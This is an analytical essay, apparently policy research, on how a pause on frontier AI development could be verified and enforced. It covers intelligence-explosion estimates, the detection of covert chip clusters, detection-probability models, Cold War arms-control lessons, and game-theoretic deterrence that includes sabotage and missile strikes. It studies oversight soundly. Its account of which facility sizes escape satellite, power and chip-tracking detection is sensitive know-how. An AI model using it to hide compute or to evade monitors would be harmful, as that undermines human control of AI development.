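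Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it more evenly balanced whether AI progress would sustain its own acceleration. For that to happen, AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks and do them with less and less compute. Tadepalli estimates that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough. The efficiency gains are barely sufficient, because each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress could slow down if that figure were below 2. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which a covert project would be likely to face.

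Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But METR was studying a company with abundant compute, so its finding is weak evidence about a hidden project. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. They also cite evidence that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, but by a factor of 1.5 at small scale. A project with few chips might therefore fall further behind than Gan's equation implies.

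There is fairly strong evidence that AI already speeds up research at a well-supplied company, but much weaker evidence that a small project with a fixed stock of chips would speed up tenfold. Gan's law may therefore be too pessimistic about such projects, but a government that accepts only a 5% risk cannot rule out rapid acceleration on this evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that software improvements alone, which a project could attempt without new chips, might compress years of progress into months or less.

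Anthropic's models also illustrate why a threshold based only on harmlessness could be too high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July 2026 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### If progress does not accelerate

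A lower threshold increases the time a violator needs to reach the danger level, even if AI never speeds up research, because it adds steps and each step takes time.

Acceleration determines how much time the extra steps add. Suppose a government can estimate a covert project's speed at F = 0, and that at this speed the project would need 255 months to cover the whole range. The table shows what happens if the project's speed later changes, allowing 24 months for detection and response.

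| Change in speed between F = 0 and F = 1 | Time left from 0.5 | Time left from 0.8 | Highest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a tenth | 756 months | 408 months | 0.99 |
| Stays the same | 127 months | 51 months | 0.91 |
| Rises tenfold | 24 months | 6.5 months | 0.50 |

If progress stays steady or slows down, a covert project would need more than four years to reach the danger level even from a threshold of 0.8, and there is little reason to set the threshold lower. If progress speeds up tenfold, the project would need about six months from the same threshold. A government that assumed steady progress would set the threshold at 0.91, and if progress then accelerated, the project would need less than three months.

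## How long a covert AI project could stay hidden

No government has yet had to catch a covert AI project during a pause, so there is no record of how quickly one would be discovered. Estimates start from what such a project would need (chips, electricity, a building and people) and how easily outsiders could notice each.

### What monitors can look for

Sales records are the natural place to start looking for hidden chips, because a few companies make almost all advanced AI chips and know who bought them. If a country declares fewer chips than it bought, the difference is a first estimate of how many are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million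 chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is, and a public catalogue of large data centres covers the sites of only 15% of the chips.

Smuggled chips are harder to trace because the official records end when the chips leave legal trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, the public evidence covers less than half of the smuggling. Export controls are looser than the chip tracking that treaty drafts propose, and these figures don't show that one project could gather all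 the smuggled chips in secret. But those chips would already be missing from the records when a pause began.

Monitors can also look for a data centre's heat and electricity use. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment outside the building, though not the chips inside, and this equipment is less distinctive at smaller facilities. The figures in the table are from Koopmanschap and Barten.

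| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Power use | Cooling equipment visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. The four it missed used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable, but they warn that this conclusion rests on a single analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They cannot rule out that a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection.

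Electricity records can help reveal a covert data centre because data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so a steady load is grounds for suspicion but not proof. The United States alone has 137 known mining sites, some of them using up to 500 MW. For large facilities the list of suspects is manageable, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at about 500 worldwide. It also notes that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At its figure of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, 500,000 H100s would use about 650 MW, but chips five years newer would need only about 60 MW for the same computing power.

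*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so the component suppliers' records could reveal an undeclared site. Inspectors could also compare a declared data centre with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

The people involved may be the best source of evidence. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so others might notice if a government recruited several of the best and they stopped publishing or changing jobs as usual. Whistleblowers and spies can also expose a project, even if its chips are spread over many small clusters, where satellites are of little use. The chance of this grows with the number of people who know. If each of 300 staff has a 1 in 5,000 chance of informing in any month, the chance that at least one does is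 about 6% a month. With 30 staff, it is only 0.6%.

AI might make human sources both more valuable and harder to run in a state with strong counterintelligence. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but fill the world with disinformation, making human sources more important. It also suggests that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign case officers will operate.

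Some of these methods need the suspect's cooperation. Satellites can photograph any country, but aircraft need access to its airspace, its utilities have to supply electricity records, and it has to let inspectors in. Barnett expects states to resist opening military data centres and classified research programmes. An analyst might spot an unusual cooling plant within weeks, but governments might then argue for a year about whether to demand an inspection to confirm the suspicion.

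A rogue actor might instead misuse chips that it has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could handle this more easily, because they would know where the chips are and could, in the worst case, insist that the whole facility be switched off. They consider finding hidden chips the part of enforcement most likely to fail, but most of the eight proposals they review for AI agreements or their verification give more attention to declared chips.

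### Detection as a monthly chance

The simplest way to turn these signs into a detection time is to assume that monitors have the same chance m of finding the project each month. The probability that it survives w months unseen is then

P(unseen for w months) = e^(−mw)

At a detection rate of 5% a month, 55% of covert projects would survive one year, 30% two years and 17% three years. Monitors would need 60 months to have a 95% chance of finding a project. Gan uses the same formula with rates of 3.2% to 6.7% a month, which are the rates Gan's example agreement would require. Nobody has measured what rates real monitors could achieve.

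The formula also shows how good monitoring must be for a given threshold. The time available for detection is the breakout time minus the response time. The table gives the monthly detection rate needed to keep the chance of missing a project within that time below a chosen level.

| Time available for detection | At most 20% missed | At most 10% missed | At most 5% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13% | 19% | 25% |
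| 24 months | 6.7% | 9.6% | 12.5% |
| 36 months | 4.5% | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| 60 months | 2.7% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

Suppose that breakout takes three years, the top of the range that advocates of a margin ask for, and that governments need six months to respond. Monitors then have 30 months to find a project, and they need a detection rate of 10% a month to keep the risk of failure at 5%. At that rate, they would find the average project after 10 months. Whatever the rate, being 95% sure of finding a project takes about three times the average detection time. A government that based its margin on the average would therefore be too optimistic, because 37% of projects would still be hidden after that time.

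Using several detection methods together can raise the chance of finding a covert project. If satellites, sales records and informants each had an independent 2% chance of finding it in a given month, the combined chance would be about 6%. But the methods may not be independent. A small site is hard to find from either its cooling equipment or its electricity use, so a project that escapes one of these methods will often escape the other.

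Assuming a constant monthly chance of detection may also overstate how well monitoring works, because some projects are better hidden than others. Monitors tend to find the careless ones first, so projects that survive the first year are harder to find than the average project was at the start. Suppose that half of all projects face a 9% chance of detection each month and the other half face 1%. The average chance at the start is still 5%, but about 44% of projects would remain hidden after two years, compared with 29% if every project faced a 5% chance.

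| Time since the project began | Still hidden if all face 5% | Still hidden if half face 9% and half 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 61% |
| 2 years | 30% | 45% |
| 3 years | 17% | 37% |
| 5 years | 5% | 28% |

After three years, about 95% of the surviving projects in the mixed group are well-hidden ones, so a project that stays hidden for three years may well stay hidden for six. Being 95% sure of finding a project would take 19 years instead of five. Any spread in detection rates has this effect, because the well-hidden projects add more survivors than the careless ones remove. Governments therefore cannot count on a very long breakout time to make up for weak monitoring.

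A covert project could become easier to detect over time as staff leave or fall out with their employers, the project grows and needs more chips and power, and analysts combine clues that meant little separately. Monitoring technology may improve too. But some of the best evidence appears early, when a rogue actor diverts chips and builds or converts a site. If monitors miss that stage, they might have to wait for an informant.

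### Estimates of what a state could hide

The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the United States and China could find about 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce, and chip companies' customer records would lead investigators to most of the others.

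The forecasters considered a competent Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and assumed that the United States also carries out its side of the monitoring competently. Their median estimate is that the effort could acquire about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, with an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4%. They think a secret American project could probably divert a similar share, though they studied that case less closely.

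One branch of the scenario gives the covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25% of the total, half the median estimate of 0.5%. The project would still be large by today's standards, though slightly smaller than Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips already smuggled into China. Those smuggled chips amount to roughly 3% of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, if each of the 20.2 million counts as one H100-equivalent. The smugglers had several years and faced weaker controls, and a deal might expose many of their chips. Even so, the 0.5% median seems to depend on much better enforcement than export controls have had so far.

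The AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 10% chance that a covert AI project would reach top-expert level undetected before 2040. One of the scenario's co-authors estimates a roughly 20% risk that a covert project would overtake the deal or be on track to do so.

These percentages measure different things. The 98.5% is the share of chips that investigators could locate, and *Introducing Plan A* applies it to China's chips as well as the world's. The unlocated 1.5% of China's stock would be much less computing power than 1.5% of the world's. The 0.5% is what one project could gather at the start, before monitors have had years to look for it.

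The 10% is the chance that a project both stays hidden and succeeds. A project might remain secret until 2040 and still fall short of top-expert level, so the chance of staying hidden could be far higher than 10%. If every project needed ten years to succeed, a 10% chance of succeeding unseen would imply that monitors had at most a 2% chance of finding a given project each month. The forecast could therefore hold even with rather poor detection if covert projects are slow.

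The co-author's 20% also includes projects that others discover only when the project is already close enough to force them to abandon the deal. It is one person's overall judgment, and the forecasters say that their team had different intuitions about covert projects. Neither figure can simply replace the other when calculating the margin.

The forecasters expect a covert project to be slow because it has few chips. They estimate that it would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. *Introducing Plan A* reports that hidden chips on this scale would take more than a decade to produce a decisive military advantage. The forecasters also expect the project to struggle to use permitted AI for its research, because monitors would watch for such requests. They assume that by 2040 governments will have lie detectors and better ways to verify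 what chips are doing. If those tools don't work, detection will be harder than they expect.

A thirtieth is still much more than the 1/200 assumed in the earlier example. With 24 months for detection and response, using a thirtieth instead would lower the highest safe threshold in that example from 0.73 to about 0.50.

Finding a fixed number of hidden chips also becomes harder as the world makes more chips. To rule out a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents, investigators must account for 99.5% of the world's supply if it totals 20 million, and 99.95% if it totals 200 million.

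### Whether a lower threshold makes violations easier to find

A lower threshold gives the rogue actor more illegal work to do, so monitors have more time to find the project. If the monthly chance of detection stays at 5%, and the lower threshold increases the time available for detection from one year to three, the chance of missing the project falls from 55% to 17%.

A low threshold may also make a covert project easier to detect. A few trusted engineers might be enough if the permitted AI can already do most of the research, but with weaker AI a rogue actor has to hire more human researchers, each of whom is a possible informant. A low threshold also makes large training runs rare, so monitors who find evidence of one have less reason to think it innocent.

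But a low threshold turns more activities into violations. If the limit on training compute is low, inspectors have to look for facilities that resemble ordinary offices or warehouses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that use more than 0.1 MW, compared with 335 to 1,325 that use more than 10 MW. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much electricity as the smaller sites. Inspectors would spend much of their time on harmless buildings and minor breaches.

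More actors can commit a small violation, too. If each covert project independently has a 5% chance of succeeding undetected, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten projects and 64% with twenty.

Someone who trains a model slightly above a low threshold has broken the rules but may still be years from the danger level. Monitors can miss that breach for a while, as long as they find the project before it becomes dangerous. They must, however, detect any facility large enough to cover the remaining distance quickly. Lowering the threshold doesn't reduce the size of the facility needed. Better methods would, by reducing the computing power needed for dangerous AI, but they would do so under a high threshold as well.

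A threshold can therefore be low without requiring the same effort against every breach. Governments could use occasional checks and penalties for small clusters, and reserve their best intelligence for large ones. Small breaches would still add up, because a group that secretly trained a better model and shared it would give other rogue actors a head start.

### The Wiesner curve

Cold War arms negotiators faced a similar question. Around 1960 Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser, proposed that the amount of inspection should depend on how far disarmament had gone. On the graph of this relationship, known as the Wiesner curve, the need for inspection is low while each side still has thousands of weapons and rises steeply as the permitted number falls towards zero.

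The idea offered a way around a dispute that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The politics of verification* traces to 1946. The United States wanted a working system of control before it gave up its nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted an agreement to disarm first and regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage. In 1961 the two governments agreed on principles for complete disarmament, but the United States insisted on checking the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, accepted strict control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments".

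Inspectors enforcing an AI pause can work out how many chips are missing only if they know how many a country has kept, including those in military use. But a government that lets rivals count and examine its chips may also reveal what it uses them for. SIPRI makes the same point about Cold War monitoring, where evidence of compliance could also help the other side aim its missiles. Mutual inspection may be easier if inspectors can confirm how many chips a site has without learning what runs on them, but this would not reveal whether a declared data centre was secretly training a prohibited model.

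The Wiesner curve suggests that a lower pause threshold needs more inspection. A secret project with 100,000 chips might give a country little advantage if its rivals can all use very capable AI, but it could put that country far ahead if everyone else has stopped at a much lower level. The incentive to cheat, and the harm from failing to catch cheating, could therefore rise as the threshold falls.

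The analogy with nuclear disarmament is weaker for catastrophes that do not depend on who is ahead. An AI system that could escape human control or help someone release a pathogen would be dangerous however strong rivals' AI was, although stronger AI might help them defend themselves. A lower threshold also gives inspectors more time, because a state with hidden chips still has to develop a dangerous model, whereas a state that hides a bomb during disarmament already has the weapon. A lower threshold may therefore require better inspection to protect the balance of power, while making it easier to prevent the most extreme dangers in time.

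### States, companies and small groups

A large state is the most dangerous rogue actor because it could gather enough chips to reach the danger level quickly. It also controls its own airspace, utilities and military sites, so it can refuse most forms of inspection. But foreign intelligence agencies would watch it more closely than they would watch any other actor, and a project with hundreds of thousands of chips needs a lot of power and many staff. The AI Futures Project's estimates concern this kind of actor and should not be applied to a country whose government is trying to enforce the pause.

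A company would find it harder than a state to hide a covert project. Its government can search its premises, question its employees and demand its electricity bills, and chip sales records often show how many chips it bought. The easiest way for it to cheat might be to misuse data centres it has already declared, so monitors would want to verify what the chips there are doing. But the government has to want to catch the company. If officials secretly support it, foreign monitors face nearly the same problem as with a state project, and would also have difficulty proving that the state is responsible.

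A small group is the hardest kind of violator to detect, but it would also take the longest to succeed. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has 1/500 of the computing power of the state's covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario. By Gan's equation, the group would advance about 22 times more slowly, so work that took the state three years would take the group about 67. For now, a small group's lack of chips protects others more than the chance of detecting it does.

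That protection depends on how much computing power dangerous AI requires. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that AI projects are probably easy to see now because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. *Introducing Plan A* argues that once someone can train a dangerous model on the hardware of an ordinary university laboratory, agreements between countries that do not trust each other become impossible. A few scattered computers would be enough for a violation, and inspectors could not rule them out.

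## From detection to response: what deters a secret breakout

Finding a covert project does not stop it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, addressed this problem in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). He argued that even very good inspectors may fail to deter a government from breaking an arms agreement, because the government may expect to prevent or endure the other side's reaction (Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*).

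An earlier study, Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), sorted the possible reactions into four kinds: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public soon forgets. He thought restorative measures would also deter weakly, because a violator that is caught ends up no worse off than if there had been no agreement, and one that escapes notice comes out ahead. To deter cheating, the injured country has to do more than restore the balance, and it must accept the expense and danger of a renewed arms competition.

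If someone breaks an AI pause, the obvious response is for the other countries to resume development. That is a restorative measure, so it has the weakness Iklé described.

### Confirming the evidence, deciding and acting

Evidence that convinces one government may not convince the partners whose help it needs, so governments spend part of the response time confirming the evidence before they decide what to do and act.

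*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty centred on the United States and China, lets any party request an inspection of a suspected site. If the treaty's executive council agrees by consensus, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. A day is too little time to move a large cluster of chips unnoticed, but it is enough to send a copy of a model elsewhere.

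However, the 24 hours begin only after the council has agreed, and a member hiding a project or protecting an ally could withhold its consent. The country under inspection also has to approve the inspectors. Under the draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification programme and receive everything the treaty's technical body collects. This partly solves the problem, because either country could reach its own verdict without a vote.

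Deciding can take much longer. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to persuade many of its allies. The Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and could not convince critics that the plant had made weapons. Roberts adds that allies may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing the violator, and that countries not threatened by a violation have little reason to help enforce the rules.

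That last problem should be smaller for AI if governments believe that a catastrophe would reach everyone. Barnett similarly argues that although leaders may be unwilling to commit to military force, those worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement. This argument is weaker several years into a pause, when the leaders who negotiated it may have left office.

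Past cases give little reason to expect a quick response. Writing in 2001, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change of regime. Iraq and North Korea had by then resisted nearly a decade of pressure. North Korea went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons it no longer had. Neither case threatened every government at once, as a dangerous AI project might, but both are reasons to doubt that a response would take only a few months.

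### Resuming development, sanctions, sabotage and force

Paused companies could resume development fairly quickly, because they would probably still have their chips and many of their staff. This would cancel the violator's advantage but would not stop the violator. Cancelling the advantage helps if the danger is that one country will dominate the rest. If the danger is an AI that escapes human control, a second country racing towards it makes matters worse.

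Sanctions carry less risk, and the draft treaty would begin with diplomacy and economic pressure. Sanctions have sometimes worked. Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, said they played an important part in bringing North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s. But Iklé expected them to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and to fade as the injured country returned to its other interests. Sanctions also act slowly, and a covert project close to the danger level may already have all the chips it needs.

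Sabotage acts on the project directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will disable any rival AI project that threatens their survival, and that the threat of this will deter such projects. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Its ladder of escalation starts with espionage and moves on to covert sabotage, such as degrading training runs or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missile strikes on them, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

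The main objection to sabotage is that it may only delay a project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A delay still has some value because it adds to the breakout time, but someone has to use that time to end the project.

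Saboteurs also need to know what to attack and when. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that the red lines for AI development are unclear, that visibility into it is limited, and that attacks would be hard to attribute. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that poor visibility is a bigger problem than the proposal allows.

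Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage works by disrupting a project, so nobody has to know who did it. Even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. They also note that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, but a covert project would be smaller than a frontier developer's and might occupy several sites. Their argument is therefore stronger for a rival that races openly than for a covert one.

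Force is the fastest way to destroy a known data centre. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nothing can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as normal. But using force risks war, above all between states with nuclear weapons, and a violator may not take the threat seriously if it doubts its rivals would accept that risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects become resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

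These weaknesses are a reason to draw the line earlier. Hendrycks has suggested that fully automated AI research should trigger sabotage. MIRI thinks this is about as late as anyone could react, and would rather draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, but they accept that states could commit to earlier lines, with wider margins, if it proves faster.

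Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would set the earliest threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Its draft agreement leaves the chips in use because of the cost, and relies on strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules.

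### Gan's agreement game

Gan works out when the threat to resume development is enough to sustain a pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower can pause under an agreement. At a review date, each chooses to pause or to advance in secret. Before any monitoring, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | Both get 2.5 | Leader gets 0.6, follower gets 3.2 |
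| **Leader advances** | Leader gets 3.2, follower gets 0.6 | Both get 1.0 |

Gan builds these payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and a country that breaks out unanswered gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

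Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring can change this. Suppose that monitors find a secret project at an average rate of m findings a month, and that a finding helps only if it comes within a response window of w months. The window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart. By the same formula as for detection times, the chance of catching a breakout within the window is

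1 − e^(−mw)

If monitors catch it in time, the other country restarts, and both get the 1.0 that a race is worth. If they don't, the violator gets 3.2. A country will keep to the agreement if restraint is worth at least as much as this gamble:

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Writing C for the payoff from mutual restraint, T for an unanswered breakout and R for a race, this becomes

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R))

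The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. Here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, a detection rate of 0.032 per month is enough to deter a breakout. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a project and would catch only 32% of breakouts in time.

Such low odds of detection are enough because a violator has more to lose than to gain. Its payoff is 0.7 higher than under restraint if it succeeds, but 1.5 lower if it gets caught. Iklé argued for a response that goes beyond restoration, and a harsher response would make even lower odds sufficient. If a violator that got caught also lost another 1.0, perhaps through sanctions, monitors would need to catch only 22% of breakouts, by a calculation from Gan's payoffs.

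The two countries will also accept only so much monitoring. In the example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The agreement can hold only if that rate is enough for deterrence, so the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months. Even then, both countries might race, because each does better by racing if it expects the other to.

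The threat to restart must also be credible. It is credible with these payoffs, because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. But the risks in the game are milder than those in Gan's own scenario of AI development, where the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start and 2.3% if both keep to a three-year pause. At those risks, a leader that discovered an early breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If AI is very dangerous, a pause may therefore need some response other than a threat to race.

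Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is also hypothetical. The game also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, a dispute over evidence of the kind Roberts describes would shorten the window for responding to the violation or prevent a response altogether.

### Deterring a violator and stopping one

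An agreement that deterred on these terms would protect poorly against a rogue actor that wasn't deterred, since about two breakouts in three would succeed. Some actors might well go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues say that deterrence requires rational actors, so they want to keep AI chips away from extremists and rogue regimes. MIRI adds that fear or ambition might lead even an established government to take risks it would normally refuse, especially if it thought a rival was about to get there first.

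To stop such an actor, monitors have to find it in time, whatever it expects. If governments will accept a chance β that a breakout succeeds, they need

m ≥ ln(1/β)/w

The table applies this formula to Gan's inputs. The last column shows how long the window would have to be if the countries funded the most monitoring they were willing to pay for, which is 0.0556 findings a month.

| Breakouts that succeed | Findings a month needed with a 12-month window | Window needed with 0.0556 findings a month |
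|---|---|---|
| 68% (enough to deter) | 0.032 | 6.9 months |
| 50% | 0.058 | 12 months |
| 20% | 0.13 | 29 months |
| 10% | 0.19 | 41 months |
| 5% | 0.25 | 54 months |

Holding a secret breakout's chance of success to 5% with a 12-month window takes about 0.25 findings a month, 4.5 times as many as the countries would pay for. The monitoring would cost each country 6.7, more than the 2.5 that restraint is worth to it. They would agree to it only if monitoring cost less than a quarter of what Gan assumes. Otherwise, holding success to 5% would take a 54-month window, nearly eight times as long as deterrence requires.

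The gap might be smaller in practice. In the game, an unanswered breakout raises the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 20%, and governments that expected a greater danger might pay for much more monitoring. But for any given window, stopping nearly all breakouts takes many more findings than making them not worth the risk.

The height of the pause threshold therefore depends on whether the aim is to deter violators or to stop one that cannot be deterred. Take the earlier example of a covert project with 1/200 of the leading developer's compute and no new chips, and allow six months for the response. Suppose the window now ends when the project reaches top-expert level, and monitors make 0.0556 findings a month. Deterrence needs a window of 6.9 months and so a breakout time of about 13 months, which allows a threshold of 0.84 on the scale from automated engineering (0) to top-expert level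 (1). Holding the violator's chance of success to 5% needs a breakout time of about 60 months, which lowers the threshold to 0.51. These figures combine two invented examples, but they show how much the choice of aim could change the threshold.

How dangerous an actor is depends on its supply of chips as well as on how hard it is to deter. An extremist group may care little about punishment, but its shortage of chips gives monitors longer to find it. The hardest case is a large state whose leaders have decided to take the risk, because no threat would deter them.

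### A response window that shrinks during the pause

An agreement that deters violators when it begins may not deter them later. In Gan's example, the follower starts the pause six months behind the leader. It would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader's methods, and that progress slows as the gap closes. Both countries stop improving their AI during the pause, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. A follower that breaks out later therefore starts with more computing power and catches up sooner.

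| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so the agreement fails once it is worth less than that. This happens at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. The leader's AI is still exactly as far ahead then as it was at the start, so nothing visible has changed.

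A fixed deadline for detection would fail in the same way. Finding a breakout after ten months is soon enough at the beginning of the pause, but a year into the pause, the same delay would let the follower overtake the leader first. Stopping determined violators also becomes harder. By month 24, limiting their success rate to 5% would take 0.52 findings a month, about twice as many as at the start.

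Each month the leader takes to restart after monitors find the breakout shortens the agreement by about four months. The agreement lasts until month 18.9 if the leader restarts immediately, month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and month 10.9 if it takes two.

Cheaper monitoring would prolong the agreement, which could last until month 31.8 at half the assumed cost but could not begin at twice the assumed cost. A commitment by both countries to the same safety research, with checks that they carry it out, would move the agreement's end from month 18.9 to month 25.5 by making restraint safer and therefore more valuable. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, longer than any of these periods.

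Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time. A follower that started six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up 4.4 months after the start, and no agreement could hold at the assumed cost of monitoring. The speed of AI development matters much less. When Gan doubles the time from automated engineering to top-expert level to 36 months and keeps the other targets the same, the date of failure moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

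All these dates depend on the premise that a temporary lead is decisive. Gan treats a breakout as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the same simulation, however, if the follower breaks out at the start and the leader waits out a full three-year pause, the leader still reaches top-expert level first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level and date. The breakout succeeds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use its AI against the leader before the leader recovers.

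*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and assumes that whoever first develops human-level AI, and keeps control of it, dominates everyone else completely. It contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here I is the fixed cost of acting, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the other side's weapons before it can retaliate. As π approaches zero, no prize is large enough to justify acting. The loser of the AI race cannot retaliate this way, so fear of retaliation does not restrain the winner.

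If that assumption is right, only a response that arrives before the violator finishes can deter it. But if leads are rarely decisive, governments worried about domination by a rival have longer to respond than Gan's window suggests. They have no extra time to prevent catastrophes that don't depend on who is ahead.

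## Why the safe threshold falls over time, and whether it already lies below existing models

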